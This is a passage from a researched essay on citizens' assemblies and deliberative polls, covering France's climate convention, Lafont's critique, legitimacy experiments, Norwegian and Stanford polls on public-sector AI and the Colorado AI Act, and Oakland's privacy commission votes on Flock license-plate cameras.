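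The assembly's members had approved a duty on the state, but the government proposed a weaker measure on the same subject, which they had not agreed to. Similarly, an assembly that accepted police cameras on condition that the data is deleted within three weeks would not have accepted cameras whose data can be kept for a year, even if a press release claimed that it had.

### France's climate convention

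President Emmanuel Macron announced the Citizens' Convention for Climate in 2019, after months of protest that had begun over a fuel tax. Its 150 members, chosen by lottery, met from October 2019 to June 2020. They had to find ways to cut France's greenhouse gas emissions by at least 40 percent from 1990 levels by 2030, in a spirit of social justice. Macron promised that their proposals would go *sans filtre* ("without a filter") to a referendum, to a vote in parliament or directly into regulations.

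The convention produced 149 proposals. In June 2020 Macron said he accepted all but three. The exceptions included a tax on dividends and a lower speed limit on motorways. But the political scientist Dimitri Courant, whose figures Germann and colleagues cite, found that the government had rejected 53 percent of the proposals and watered down or modified another 37 percent. That leaves about 10 percent, or roughly 15 proposals, adopted unchanged. When members met again in early 2021 to grade the government's response, they gave it an average of 3.3 out of 10.

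Whether 146 proposals were accepted or only 15 depends largely on what counts as acceptance. Members wanted to end domestic flights wherever a train could make the trip in under four hours. The climate law of August 2021 set the threshold at two and a half hours, which spared most of the routes. A minister could call that proposal accepted, but a member could reasonably disagree. The convention also wanted a referendum on adding climate protection to the first article of the constitution. The two houses of parliament could not agree on the wording, and the government gave up in July 2021.

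Macron's promise had no legal force and committed neither the ministries that drafted the bill nor the lawmakers who amended it. Ireland's procedure includes a committee stage and requires the government to explain refusals and, according to the Institute for Government, to set a timetable for whatever it accepts. Even so, Irish governments have let some proposals drop, including one for fixed parliamentary terms.

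France's record is worse than average. *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (Van Dijk and Lefevere, 2022) cites an OECD review of 55 mini-publics, in which about four in ten had all of their recommendations implemented, five in ten had some and one in ten had none. In a Spanish study of 39 participatory processes of various kinds, only one in ten had all of its recommendations implemented. Governments therefore often adopt only part of an assembly's advice, and organizers who tell members otherwise are likely to disappoint them.

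### Lafont's objection

The political philosopher Cristina Lafont argues in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?* (2017) that if a government adopted everything an assembly recommended, it would make the political system less democratic.

1. A law is democratically legitimate only if the people who must obey it can come to endorse it for reasons they accept. It is not enough that the law is a good one.
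2. When an assembly settles a question, everyone else is left out of the reasoning. They can regard the result as their own only if they have grounds to expect that it matches what they would have concluded themselves.
3. The quality of the assembly's discussion does not provide those grounds. If quality were the point, a panel of experts might do better, and there would be no need for members to resemble the public.
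4. The members' resemblance to the public does not provide them either. On a divisive question the assembly itself divides, and people outside can't know which side they would have ended up on.
5. People who are expected to go along with the decision anyway are deferring blindly, which is incompatible with governing themselves.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step. Take an Irish voter in 2017 who opposed abortion. She could read that 52 members had backed access without restriction as to reasons, but also that 29 people who had heard the same evidence had voted against it. She could not infer from the members' selection by lottery that she would have joined the 52. She could study the assembly's materials and decide for herself, but then, as Lafont points out, she would be trusting her own judgment and not the assembly's. Members who have spent months on a subject also no longer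 think as the public does. There would be little reason to convene them if they did, but the change makes them less representative of the public.

Critics replied that nobody can check every decision and that everyone defers to somebody. Lafont (2020), in *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, agrees and narrows the claim. She calls deference blind only when people have no reason at all to expect the decision to fit their own interests and values, as when a voter picks a candidate by tossing a coin. A voter who supports a party because she shares its aims is not deferring blindly, even if she knows nothing about the details of a bill.

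Lafont also denies that deferring to others becomes democratic when people freely choose it and can change their minds. Citizens who hand all decisions to a dictator do not live in a democracy, she argues, even if they can take the power back later. This challenges any account of public consent that rests on being able to refuse and withdraw. A city could vote fairly to let an assembly settle every question about police technology and keep the right to abolish the assembly, but residents would still have no say over any particular camera. The right to withdraw seems more valuable when it applies to the specific tool.

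She objects to assemblies that make decisions, or whose conclusions others are expected to accept because the assembly reached them. She supports using mini-publics to provoke argument. A minority that has lost every vote can point to a representative group that came to share its view after hearing the evidence, and can demand that the majority answer. Residents of heavily watched neighborhoods might use an assembly this way against a city council that has stopped listening to them.

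### Replies from defenders

James Fishkin, who devised the deliberative poll, replies that governments have to make a collective decision even if not everybody has thought about it. They can follow ordinary polls, which mostly record impressions of headlines, or they can follow what a similar sample thinks after a weekend of balanced information and discussion. If a jury voted once before the trial and once after it, nobody would want the judge to use the first vote. He doesn't think the public has to follow the sample blindly, either. When opinion shifts, organizers can find out why and publish the reasons for others to judge.

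The jury comparison supports Fishkin's case less than it seems to. Courts exclude jurors who might be biased and do not try to mirror the population, so people accept verdicts for reasons other than the jury's resemblance to the public. Fishkin's point about information is stronger, and Lafont could grant most of it as long as the sampled citizens only advise.

Fishkin also wants to widen participation. With the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, he proposed Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which the state would pay every voter who chose to discuss public questions in local groups. If nearly everyone took part, few people would be left to defer to those who did. Fishkin now suggests holding the discussions online with automated moderators to cut the cost. No country has held a Deliberation Day, and it would be a large undertaking for a decision about cameras.

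Hélène Landemore, a political theorist who followed the French convention closely, defends giving assemblies real power. In *Open Democracy* (2020) she argues that selection by lottery is a form of representation in its own right, and in one way more equal than election, because everyone has the same chance of serving. About 65 percent of the French members said they did not speak only for themselves. Landemore accepts that equal chances are not enough for legitimacy and that a majority must also have authorized the arrangement. Other defenders add that members can be required to explain their reasons publicly, and that they soon return to ordinary life under the rules they helped write.

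These replies weaken the claim that assembly members are a new elite. They don't fully answer the fourth step, because a member can be ordinary, conscientious and willing to explain herself and still disagree with the person she is supposed to represent. Elected politicians also disagree with many of their constituents, but voters can choose between them and later vote them out.

A council can reasonably cite an assembly as good evidence of what informed residents would accept, but not as proof that a resident who objects has consented. Lafont's objection largely does not apply to the Irish abortion vote, because the whole electorate had the final say after a long public argument. But as supporters of more powerful assemblies point out, most voters had not studied the issue as the assembly's members had.

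### What the wider public thinks of assemblies

Lafont asks whether people outside an assembly have reason to accept its conclusions. Political scientists have instead tested whether outsiders do accept them, mostly by asking people to read about an invented decision and rate it.

Germann and colleagues ran an experiment with 1,309 Irish adults in the winter of 2020 to 2021. They first asked each person whether Ireland should replace most welfare benefits with a basic income of €200 a week, paid for by higher taxes. Everyone then read that the decision had gone against them, because the researchers wanted to study losers, as winners tend to find any procedure fair. The researchers randomly assigned people to read that there had been no assembly, that an assembly had recommended the same outcome as the final decision, or that an assembly had sided with the reader and been overruled. Half read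 that parliament had made the final decision, and half that voters had made it in a referendum.

In mid-2020, Van Dijk and Lefevere had 3,102 people in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, read mock newspaper articles about how the regional government would spend €10 million on transport. In some versions, 50 randomly chosen citizens recommended two measures, and the government adopted both, one or neither. In others, the government decided on its own.

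The table gives the change in ratings compared with a decision made without an assembly.

| Experiment | What people rated | Advice followed | Advice ignored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germann and colleagues, scale of 0 to 10 | Fairness of the process | +0.96 | +0.45 |
| | Willingness to accept the decision | +0.58 | +0.14 (not significant) |
| Van Dijk and Lefevere, scale of 1 to 7 | Fairness of the process | +0.64 | −0.64 |
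| | Willingness to accept the decision | +0.45 | −0.53 |

Following the advice raised perceived fairness by about a tenth of the scale in both Ireland and Belgium. When the advice was ignored, Irish participants still thought the process slightly fairer than one with no assembly, but Belgian participants thought it less fair and trusted the government less. Adopting one of the two Belgian recommendations also left support somewhat lower, by 0.15 to 0.32 points, than if the government had never asked.

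Van Dijk and Lefevere suggest that setting up an assembly raises expectations, so that ignoring it looks insincere. They cite an earlier experiment in which one person divided $20 and kept $17. People who were allowed to speak before the division rated it as less fair than people who were not. It is unclear why the Irish results were milder. Irish people have seen their government accept some assembly proposals and drop others, which may have lowered their expectations, but the Irish and Belgian experiments also differed in topic and design. The Belgian sample had too many older, educated and politically interested men to represent Flanders as a whole.

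In the Irish experiment, a referendum raised perceived fairness by about 1.5 points and acceptance by about 1.1, more than an assembly did, even though every participant was on the losing side. Whether parliament or the voters had overruled the assembly made no significant difference. The benefits of an assembly appeared mainly among people with little trust in politicians.

*Mini-Publics, (Lack of) Representativeness, and Legitimacy Beliefs* (Germann, 2025) reports a second Irish experiment, which tested how the makeup of an assembly affects people's views of it. It again used the basic income question, with 1,308 participants, all on the losing side of the decision. An assembly that closely matched the population raised both perceived fairness and acceptance by about 0.6 standard deviations, a large effect for this kind of study. When participants read that university graduates were over-represented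 by 5 percentage points, the gain in fairness fell by almost half. A 5-point over-representation of people who initially held the opposing view had a similar effect, and a 20-point over-representation eliminated the gain.

Biases of that size are common in real assemblies, though few people hear about them. This makes it harder to know whether organizers should give extra seats to the people a technology watches most. Germann tested only the effect of having too many graduates or too many opponents, and people might be more accepting of extra seats for an affected minority. An organizer who adds them would be wise to explain why in advance.

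The newest evidence suggests that assemblies are not the best source of advice for making a decision seem legitimate. Graham (2026), in *Deliberative, Representative, or Both?*, compared them with five other sources across 42 policy issues in an experiment with 2,376 people. Assemblies made a decision seem more legitimate than having no outside advice, but experts and written consultations raised legitimacy more, and only polling lowered it. Telling people that an assembly had discussed the issue carefully or had representative members made no noticeable difference. Any kind of advice helped a parliamentary decision, but none helped a referendum. In the earlier Irish experiment, the gain from an assembly whose advice was followed also looked smaller when a referendum came next, although that difference could have been due to chance. Graham also found that advice improved the view of the process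 most among people on the losing side, but did not make them more willing to accept the outcome.

In all these experiments, researchers told participants about the assembly. Outside Ireland, many people would otherwise never hear of it. According to Saude and Suiter (2025), the evidence that publicizing an assembly's results changes minds is limited and mixed, with some cases of backlash.

In a survey covering 15 Western European countries, Pilet et al. (2023) found the strongest support for citizens' assemblies among less educated people, people who doubted their own political competence and people hostile to elites. That support depended partly on whether respondents expected an assembly to reach the outcome they wanted. People who distrust the police may therefore welcome an assembly on face recognition because they hope it will reject the technology, and some of them would probably think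 less of the assembly if it approved.

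## Deliberative polls on AI in Norway and the United States

When Ireland's assembly backed broad access to abortion, the vote showed members' views after five weekends. It did not show how many had arrived with that view, how many the evidence had persuaded, or how many would have changed their minds anyway during the national debate. A deliberative poll can answer such questions because it surveys participants at the start and compares them with a control group.

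The poll provides less detail in return. The Norwegian Board of Technology's *Citizen Workshop* (2025) summarizes how 26 people discussed AI in public services, including predictive interventions for young people. An official can learn from such a summary which worries come up and why, but 26 people are too few to estimate how many Norwegians would share those worries after the same discussion.

### Norway's experiment on AI in public decisions

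Caseworkers at NAV, Norway's labor and welfare administration, choose by hand which people on sick leave to call to a meeting about returning to work. Software that predicts how long each person will be away could help them choose. *Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports a deliberative poll on whether NAV should be open to using such software. The researchers also asked about software to help decide where refugees settle and which prisoners get parole. The team included Fishkin and Alice Siu, associate director of Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab.

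Norway had not adopted AI for any of the three decisions. Parole is the most serious of them, and software that predicts reoffending has been controversial in countries that use it, as Arnesen notes in *Enhancing public sector AI*, a policy brief on the project.

The researchers drew 24,001 names from the national population registry, and 207 people took part, fewer than one in a hundred. Of the participants, 118 discussed AI. The other 89, the control group, attended the same kind of event but discussed capturing and storing carbon dioxide. This comparison is stricter than the usual one with people who only fill in questionnaires at home. Both groups had agreed to give up a good part of a day, talked with strangers and answered the same hosts' questions, so any goodwill that came from taking part should appear in both.

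Each event took place online in June or September 2022 and lasted five hours. An automated moderator ran the small groups. Each group voted on which two questions to send to the experts, and a member of the research team asked the most popular ones. A second round covered other aspects of AI.

The article's supplement, *Knowledge and Support for Artificial Intelligence in the Public Sector* (2024), gives the average answers on a scale from 1 (oppose very strongly) to 7 (support very strongly), with 4 as the neutral point.

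| Use of AI | AI group, before | AI group, after | Control group, before | Control group, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settling refugees | 4.28 | 5.22 | 4.19 | 4.26 |
| Sick-leave meetings | 4.32 | 5.17 | 4.00 | 4.06 |
| Parole | 3.58 | 4.49 | 3.49 | 3.42 |

On parole, the AI group's average rose by 0.90 while the control group's fell by 0.07, so the estimated effect is 0.97, or nearly one step on the scale. This moved the average from mild opposition to mild support. The researchers' own statistical model gives effects of between 0.85 and 1.0 for the three uses, each with a margin of roughly half a point either way, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

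Participants in the AI group also rated their own knowledge of AI higher. The average rose by 0.4 of a step on a five-step scale, to a little below "somewhat good knowledge". Their ratings of their knowledge of how Norway settles refugees and picks people for sick-leave meetings rose by a similar amount, while the control group's ratings barely changed.

Arnesen and colleagues conclude that participants became more supportive after learning about the concrete uses. This is plausible, because "AI in government" is vague, while a program that suggests whom to invite to a meeting is easier to picture and less alarming. But the experiment shows only that the event raised both self-rated knowledge and support. The averages don't show whether the people who learned most were the ones who became more supportive, and a friendly discussion might have raised both without one causing the other.

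Surveys of the wider Norwegian public show the same pattern, with the same ambiguity. *Er norsk offentlig sektor klar for KI-revolusjonen?* (2025), a web page from fAIrgov, the research project behind the poll, reports that knowledge of AI and support for using it have risen together since 2018. It also describes a comparison of 4,206 citizens, 1,898 elected representatives and 2,979 public administrators, in which administrators rated their knowledge highest and were the keenest on AI, and citizens came last on both. But administrators may also like AI because it makes their jobs easier, which has little to do with knowledge.

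The researchers could use official registers to check who had accepted the invitation, which few organizers can do. Participants resembled the population in sex and income, and immigrants were only slightly under-represented. But participants were more likely than non-participants to have higher education (61 percent compared with 36 percent) and to have voted in the 2021 election (81 percent compared with 69 percent). People over 70 made up 9 percent of participants and 16 percent of non-participants.

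Reweighting the sample by age, sex and county barely changed the results, but the weights left out education and voting, where the gaps were largest. The skew probably affects the final level of support more than the size of the shift, because the control group was skewed too. The poll is therefore better evidence that the event raised support for AI in refugee settlement by nearly a point than that informed Norwegians would rate it 5.2 out of 7.

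### Stanford's poll on the Colorado AI Act

Colorado passed a law in 2024 on AI systems that help make important decisions about people. If such a system led to someone being turned down, the company using it had to explain why, let the person correct wrong data and, where feasible, offer an appeal to a human. Only the state's attorney general could enforce these duties, according to a brief by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

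In October 2025 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab held a national deliberation on the law's proposals. The lab's *A National Deliberation on AI Policies* lists 202 participants from across the United States and 52 from Colorado, with control groups of 273 and 67. The participants discussed AI in the workplace, health care and housing, along with consumers' rights and the legal responsibilities of companies that build and use AI. The poll left out generative AI, such as chatbots, because the law mainly covered software that makes predictions and decisions. A national sample made sense because Congress had not legislated on AI and most states had introduced their own AI bills.

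Colorado's AI Act was due to take effect on 1 February 2026, but the legislature had already reopened it in a six-day special session in August 2025 that drew 150 lobbyists, according to Business Law Today's *Colorado's AI Act*. Legislators could not agree on who should be liable when a system causes harm, so they postponed the start to 30 June 2026, according to the trade magazine Government Technology.

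Governor Jared Polis then appointed a working group to rewrite the law, and it began work in October, the month of the Stanford poll. Business and technology groups often opposed civil-rights and labor groups, according to TSS Colorado's *Working group reaches consensus on fixes to Colorado AI regulations* (2026). A month before the group began, Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*, had complained that small groups inside AI companies set the rules for AI behind closed doors. The governor's group represented more interests than a company does, but it also met behind closed doors, and its members bargained on behalf of organizations.

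The group announced a unanimous proposal in March 2026, when the 2024 law had not yet taken effect, according to KUNC's *AI policy group makes recommendations* (2026). The legislature then replaced the law with a narrower one. Companies no longer have a specific duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination, meaning unfair treatment of a group by software, or to write risk policies or long impact assessments. Existing discrimination laws apply instead. Arnold & Porter's *Colorado Narrows Its AI Law but the FTC Says That's Not Enough* (2026) also lists exemptions for routine decisions, advertising and fraud prevention.

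People can still ask for corrections and for a human to reconsider a decision, and companies have 30 days to respond, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Summary of IT and AI Legislation*. The legislature kept much of the consumers' rights that the Stanford participants discussed and cut back the companies' responsibilities. It was not required to explain how this related to what participants thought.

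Rules of this kind have broad national support. In July 2025 the Program for Public Consultation's survey *Americans on Regulating Artificial Intelligence (AI)* described decision-making AI to respondents and then asked about three proposed regulations. Majorities of both Republicans and Democrats backed each one. The results give legislators a good idea of the direction people favor, but don't show whether they would still favor it after hearing a business owner and a rejected job applicant argue about the cost.

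### What 202 and 52 people can settle

A poll of this size is subject to sampling error, the difference between a sample and the population that arises because chance decided who was in the sample. For a simple random sample of *n* people, the 95 percent margin of error is about 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share giving a certain answer. The margin is widest when opinion is evenly split (*p* = 0.5), at 6.9 percentage points for 202 people and 13.6 for 52.

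If 60 percent of each sample supported a right to appeal to a human, national support among people who had been through the same event would probably be between 53 and 67 percent, which is a majority. In Colorado, where 60 percent is 31 people, the range would be 46 to 73 percent, too wide to tell whether most Coloradans would agree. The two samples would have to differ by about 15 points before we could conclude that Colorado differs from the country.

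The poll measures change more precisely than this suggests, because it asks the same people twice. If 40 of the 202 switch to supporting a rule and 20 switch away from it, support rises by 10 points, with a margin of about 7. If 20 of the 273 people in the control group switch each way, their net change is zero, with a margin of between 4 and 5. The estimated effect of the event is then 10 points, give or take 9, which is just enough to distinguish it from no effect. In the Colorado sample, a 10-point rise, with 10 people switching toward the rule and five away, has a margin of 14 even before subtracting the control group's change.

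Real margins are usually wider than the formula gives. For the *Colorado Political Climate Survey*, Sokhey, Glenn and Adler (2026) interviewed 800 Coloradans and weighted the answers to match the state. They report a margin of 4.23 points, while the formula would give 3.5. With a similar increase, Stanford's margins would be around 8 and 17 points. People who spend hours in the same small group also influence one another. In groups of ten, 52 people make only five groups, so one persuasive speaker could noticeably shift the statewide result.

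A larger sample reduces sampling error but not the bias that comes from who agrees to take part. Highly educated people were overrepresented among the Norwegian participants, and recruiting 20,000 people in the same way would not have corrected this.

The national sample can therefore detect large shifts and clear majorities, but neither sample can measure a minority's views precisely. If a tenth of the country lives in heavily watched neighborhoods, about 20 of the 202 participants would come from them, and the margin of error for their answers would be 22 points. A city considering plate readers has the same problem as Colorado, since a sample of 52 residents is affordable but too small to settle any question on which residents are closely divided.

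### Whether the new opinions last

The Norwegian researchers asked their final questions at the end of the five-hour event, when the arguments were fresh. A participant who moved from mild opposition to mild support on the parole question that afternoon might have moved back by the following month, and the two surveys would not have shown it.

The best evidence on whether the effects of deliberative polls last comes from a poll that was not about AI. In September 2019 Fishkin and his colleagues brought 523 Americans to Dallas for America in One Room, where they discussed immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy. When the researchers surveyed the participants and a control group again about a year later, the two groups still differed significantly in how they intended to vote and how they actually voted. The researchers attributed this to greater political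 engagement, with participants following politics more closely after the weekend.

This is a striking result for such a short event, and it suggests that the effects do not all fade once participants go home. But a lasting change in voting and engagement does not show that people kept the opinions on particular policies that they held when they left Dallas. For surveillance, those opinions matter most, because a city would be citing participants' approval of a specific camera system under specific rules.

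Opinions can also become outdated even if people still hold them. The Norwegians discussed AI a few months before ChatGPT appeared, and surveys found that the public rated its knowledge of AI higher in 2023 than in 2021. Someone who approved of a program that predicts the length of sick leave had not been asked about a general-purpose model that reads the whole medical file. The researchers would need to question the same people and the same control group again after a year to find out whether approval had lasted, and hold a new event with new briefing materials to find out whether it covers a changed tool.

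If participants did drift back to their old views, it would be unclear which opinion a government should respect. Fishkin's comparison with a jury supports using the opinion people held just after hearing the evidence. But residents who have to live with a camera for ten years will mostly judge it by their everyday opinions, and a council that relies on one afternoon of deliberation in 2022 may find that nobody recognizes the result as their own. Public consent includes being able to withdraw it, so a government has to give the later opinion some weight.

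### Understanding or the pull of the briefing materials

A control group can show that an event changed opinions, but not which part of the event changed them. The Norwegian AI group read about AI, discussed it and listened to experts, while the control group did none of this. Support may have risen because people understood the software better, or because the materials made it sound sensible.

Some of the Norwegian results fit the less flattering explanation, that participants warmed to AI in general rather than weighing the facts of each case. Support rose by nearly the same amount for all three uses, though a meeting about sick leave and a decision about parole raise very different concerns. If participants had been weighing the facts, one might expect the increases to differ more. Participants also rated their own knowledge, so the gain in knowledge may partly be a gain in confidence.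 However, parole remained the least popular use by a wide margin, so participants still distinguished between the cases.

The organizers reply that they design the event to prevent a slant. *Can deliberation save democracy?* (Bzdek, 2026) describes how experts from both parties vetted the briefing materials for America in One Room. The Norwegian groups chose their own questions for the experts, so participants could raise objections that the materials left out. Arnesen recommends that any government adopting the method use balanced materials and a diverse set of experts. The Stanford lab also published its briefing materials for the Colorado poll, so critics can check them for omissions.

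Deliberation doesn't always make people like a technology more, either. In *Deliberative polling increases non-expert confidence in assessments about carbon dioxide removal technologies*, Tvinnereim, Andersen and colleagues (2026) had randomly selected Norwegians discuss five ways of removing carbon dioxide from the air. Ratings of one option, bioenergy with carbon capture, rose by 0.29 on a four-point scale compared with a control group. Ratings of the other four did not change significantly, which suggests that reading a balanced booklet and having a polite conversation are not enough to raise support.

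These replies make a crude slant less likely, but they don't separate the effect of information from that of discussion. A better design adds a group that receives only the briefing. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *California Considers*, a poll of more than 700 Californians in early 2023, had two control groups, one of which received the video briefing. If the opinions of people who only receive the briefing change as much as those of people who deliberate, the briefing caused the change and critics should concentrate on its content. If their opinions hardly change, the discussions and expert panels were the cause. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* cites two earlier experiments that also tested parts of the method separately.

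Newer evidence suggests that one-to-one information accounts for much of the opinion change in deliberative polls. In *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026), 4,088 Americans each chatted with one of six AI models for ten minutes on average. Most discussed policy proposals from earlier deliberative polls, while others discussed travel. Across the 65 proposals, the policy chats tended to move opinions in the same direction as the polls had, and the travel chats did not. But opinions spread out slightly after the chats, whereas in the polls they drew together and the gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed. Discussion with people who disagree seems to bring opinions together in a way that information alone does not.

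Hewitt and colleagues treat the agreement as a good sign for the chatbots because they use deliberative polls as their standard for healthy influence. Someone who doubts the polls could instead suspect that the polls and the chatbots share a slant, which would also produce agreement. The study can't show which explanation is right.

Even a perfectly balanced event leaves open whether participants reconsidered their views. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) describes two groups whose final opinions look identical. In one, everyone moves the same proportion of the way toward the group's average, so the strongest skeptic remains the strongest skeptic. In the other, people reconsider, and some skeptics and supporters change places. Averages like those from Norway can't distinguish the two groups. Researchers who have each person's answers can, by checking how much the ranking of participants from most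 skeptical to most supportive changed, and it would be useful if they routinely published the result.

Familiarity with AI doesn't guarantee approval. *Colorado 2026 AI & Data Center Opinion Survey* (Flaherty, 2026) found that 66 percent of 1,389 Colorado voters viewed AI unfavorably. *Majority of Coloradans Dislike AI, New Survey Finds* (Wilson, 2026) reports that 60 percent had used an AI tool in the previous year and that dislike was strongest among voters under 45, at 81 percent. The Norwegian events taught people about particular uses with a clear public purpose, which is different from using a chatbot at work and worrying about one's job. The stated purpose may win people over.

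A poll about a dual-use tool could mislead if the briefing leaves out some of the tool's uses. A briefing on license plate readers could give accurate figures on car theft, present critics of the cameras fairly, and never mention that school officials elsewhere had used them to check where pupils live. Participants would learn a lot and probably become more supportive, and comparison with a control group would show that the event had caused the increase. An organizer could test for this by giving half the participants a briefing on the advertised purpose and the other half the same briefing plus a record of how police have used the cameras in other towns. If support is about as high in the second group, the city has much better grounds for saying that informed residents accept the cameras.

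## Oakland's privacy commission and its license-plate cameras

Oakland, a California city of about 440,000 people, has a standing commission of residents. The police must consult it before they buy a surveillance tool or put an existing one to a new use, and they must report to it every year. Participants in a deliberative poll, by contrast, are not asked again when the police want to use the data for something new. In October 2025 the commission advised against expanding the city's network of license plate readers, but the city council approved the expansion two months later.

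### How a surveillance ordinance works

Oakland's Privacy Advisory Commission grew out of a fight over the Domain Awareness Center, a federally funded hub the city was building in 2013 to combine camera feeds and other city and port data. After residents protested for months, the city council confined the project to the port in 2014. In 2016 the council set up the commission as a permanent body to review such plans earlier. The mayor and the eight council members each pick one of its nine members.

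The same year, the ACLU launched a national campaign called Community Control Over Police Surveillance, with a model law for cities to adapt. More than 20 local governments have since passed a version, including San Diego, after a dispute over cameras on its streetlights. Under the model law, a police department that wants a new tool goes through these steps:

1. The department publishes an impact report on what the tool does, what it costs and how it could affect residents' rights.
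2. It publishes a draft use policy, with rules on who may search the data, for what reasons, how long the department keeps it and who else may see it.
3. The council holds a public hearing.
4. The council votes, and the department may not buy or use the tool without its approval.
5. Every year afterward, the department reports on how it used the tool, and the council can reconsider.
6. If the city breaks the law, residents can sue.

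Oakland passed its version in 2018 and added a review by the commission before the council's hearing. The ACLU of Northern California's statement welcoming the law, *Oakland Becomes Latest Municipality to Reclaim Local Control Over Surveillance Technologies*, described it as requiring "review and approval" by both bodies. However, only the council's approval is binding, because the commission can only recommend.

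The council must also approve new uses of a tool it has already accepted. A police department memo for the June meeting, included in the Oakland Privacy Advisory Commission's *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda* (2026), lists the commission's three choices after each annual report. The commission can find that the tool's benefits outweigh its costs and that civil rights are safe, recommend that the city stop using the tool, or propose changes to the use policy.

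### How Flock's cameras reached Oakland

The council voted unanimously when it first approved a plate-reader policy. The City of Oakland press release *Councilmembers Reid & Taylor’s Effort To Advance OPD’s Automated License Plate Reader* credits then-councilmembers Treva Reid and Loren Taylor, whose districts had the most crime, with keeping the policy from stalling in committee.

The Oakland Police Department later had to disclose, in its *Automated License Plate Reader Surveillance Impact Report* (2023), that Flock's system would let officers search for a car by its roof rack, logos or spare tire as well as by its plate. The department acknowledged that this might raise further privacy concerns, but thought it could use the system's log to check why officers had searched.

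In 2024 the California Highway Patrol hired Flock to install 480 license-plate cameras in Oakland and on nearby highways, and the city's police signed a three-year agreement to use the data, according to Oakland North's *Under pressure from residents, Oakland council committee backs off plate-reader contract* (2025). The commission reviewed a use policy, the council approved it on 16 July 2024, and the cameras assigned to the Oakland police began recording that month. By then the Highway Patrol, a state agency that the city's ordinance does not bind, had chosen Flock.

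### The votes of autumn 2025

In 2025 the police asked for their own contract. The council item, City of Oakland's *OPD Community Safety Cameras Policy And FLOCK Agreement*, proposed a new use policy, a two-year agreement with Flock for up to $2,252,500, and a waiver of competitive bidding. The money would keep about 290 plate readers running and add 40 live video cameras that operators could turn and zoom. Businesses and residents could also connect their own cameras to Flock's platform. The council had approved the system for photographing license plates, and the proposal would extend it to watching streets.

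Briefly's *Oakland privacy commission doesn't want Flock surveillance system expanded* reports that in October the commission voted 4–2 against the use policy the police needed before they could add private camera feeds. The commission did not ask the city to take down its existing plate readers.

Two commissioners resigned the week before a council committee took up the contract, according to Briefly's *Oakland rejects $2 million contract with surveillance company*. On 17 November Brian Hofer, the commission's former chair, sued the city, alleging that the police had not followed their own rules for keeping the data from agencies outside California. The same day a coalition of campaign groups urged the council to reject the whole package in a letter published by the ACLU of Northern California, *Shut Down Flock Safety’s Mass Surveillance Network* (2025).

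More than 100 people signed up to speak at the Public Safety Committee on 18 November, and the vast majority opposed the contract. After more than three hours the committee split 2–2, which kept the contract from going to the full council. Charlene Wang and Ken Houston voted for it, and Carroll Fife and Rowena Brown voted against. Fife objected that a sanctuary city, which limits its help with immigration enforcement, should not support a company linked to Donald Trump and the investor Peter Thiel (Farrell, *Oakland votes no on expanding Flock surveillance cameras*).

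The Anti Police-Terror Project, a local group that had campaigned against the contract, said it would watch the council's agendas in case the contract came back, according to Davis Vanguard's *Oakland Committee Rejects $2.25M Surveillance Contract with Flock Safety* (2025). In December the council's rules committee put the contract on the agenda for the full council's meeting five days later. This surprised many people, who had expected an amended version to go back to the Public Safety Committee first, according to the nonprofit news site Local News Matters.

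On 16 December the council heard from 145 members of the public, some for and some against, and approved the contract 7–1, with Fife voting no. Brown, who had voted against it in November, voted in favor after she and Wang wrote a set of amendments. Council member Janani Ramachandran said she was skeptical of Flock but thought the city needed the cameras.

The conditions were fairly extensive. A news-summary service lists them in Particle.news' *Oakland Council Approves Two-Year Flock Deal to Expand License-Plate Camera Network*:

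- Police may not share data with immigration authorities, or with other states' investigations into abortion or gender-affirming care.
- Two officials must approve each new arrangement for sharing data.
- Independent auditors must check compliance.
- The city must invite competing bids within 18 months.

The summary describes the audits as quarterly, which would mean eight over the contract, but Local News Matters reported five. Flock would also owe Oakland money for leaks or unauthorized disclosures. That term appears in slides from the City of Berkeley (2026), whose negotiators copied it from Oakland.

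### What the police asked for in 2026

The following spring the police sent the commission their report on 2025 and a rewritten use policy. The new policy contained the two-official rule, which requires approval from both the city administrator's chief privacy officer and the police department's head of information technology. In an emergency the police can share first and tell the privacy officer within 72 hours after the emergency ends.

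The new policy also lengthened the list of reasons for searching the database to 33 categories, from homicide and kidnapping to vandalism, littering, prostitution, animal neglect and "welfare check". The policy requires at least reasonable suspicion for a search, a standard that doesn't fit welfare checks because nobody is suspected of anything. The police also wanted to share plate data with the public works department and the city attorney so the city could fine people for illegal dumping. The police department told the commission that this would not increase the number of people who can search the system.

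This is function creep, but it happened in public, because the police had to write down the new purposes and ask for approval. On 4 June 2026 the commission voted 5–0 for the changes, according to draft minutes in its July *Privacy Advisory Commission Meeting Agenda* (2026). It asked the police only to say in next year's report whether sharing data with public works had been effective. In the same motion, it found that the cameras' benefits outweighed their costs and that civil rights were safe.

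The 4–2 vote concerned live video and private cameras, and the 5–0 vote concerned the plate readers already in place, so the second was not quite a reversal of the first. The commission's roll had also shrunk, from seven members in April to five in June, the minimum it needs to meet.

The commission sometimes rejects police recommendations. In April the police used an annual report on CrimeTracer, software that searches several city databases at once, to recommend switching to another product, Peregrine. The commission voted 5–1 to strike the recommendation and to require any new vendor to follow the existing policy. Such checks are useful because newer AI can search data that a city approved for use with older software.

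### Where matters stand

Eight months after the vote, the city had still not signed the contract. A local reporter who follows the council confirmed this repeatedly with the police, most recently for Oakland Review of Books' *What's with Oakland's Flock contract?* (2026), published on 24 August. Oakland's council authorizes contracts, and the city administrator's office signs them. The reporter guessed that the cameras were still running under the agreement with the highway patrol, which expires in 2027. Nobody had publicly explained the delay, though some people suspected that the city was waiting for the outcome of the lawsuits.

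Oakland therefore had neither the live cameras nor the link to private ones that the council had approved and the police had called necessary to keep reducing crime. The contract's protections, such as the financial penalties, presumably have no force until somebody signs it. The police have meanwhile kept the plate readers on.

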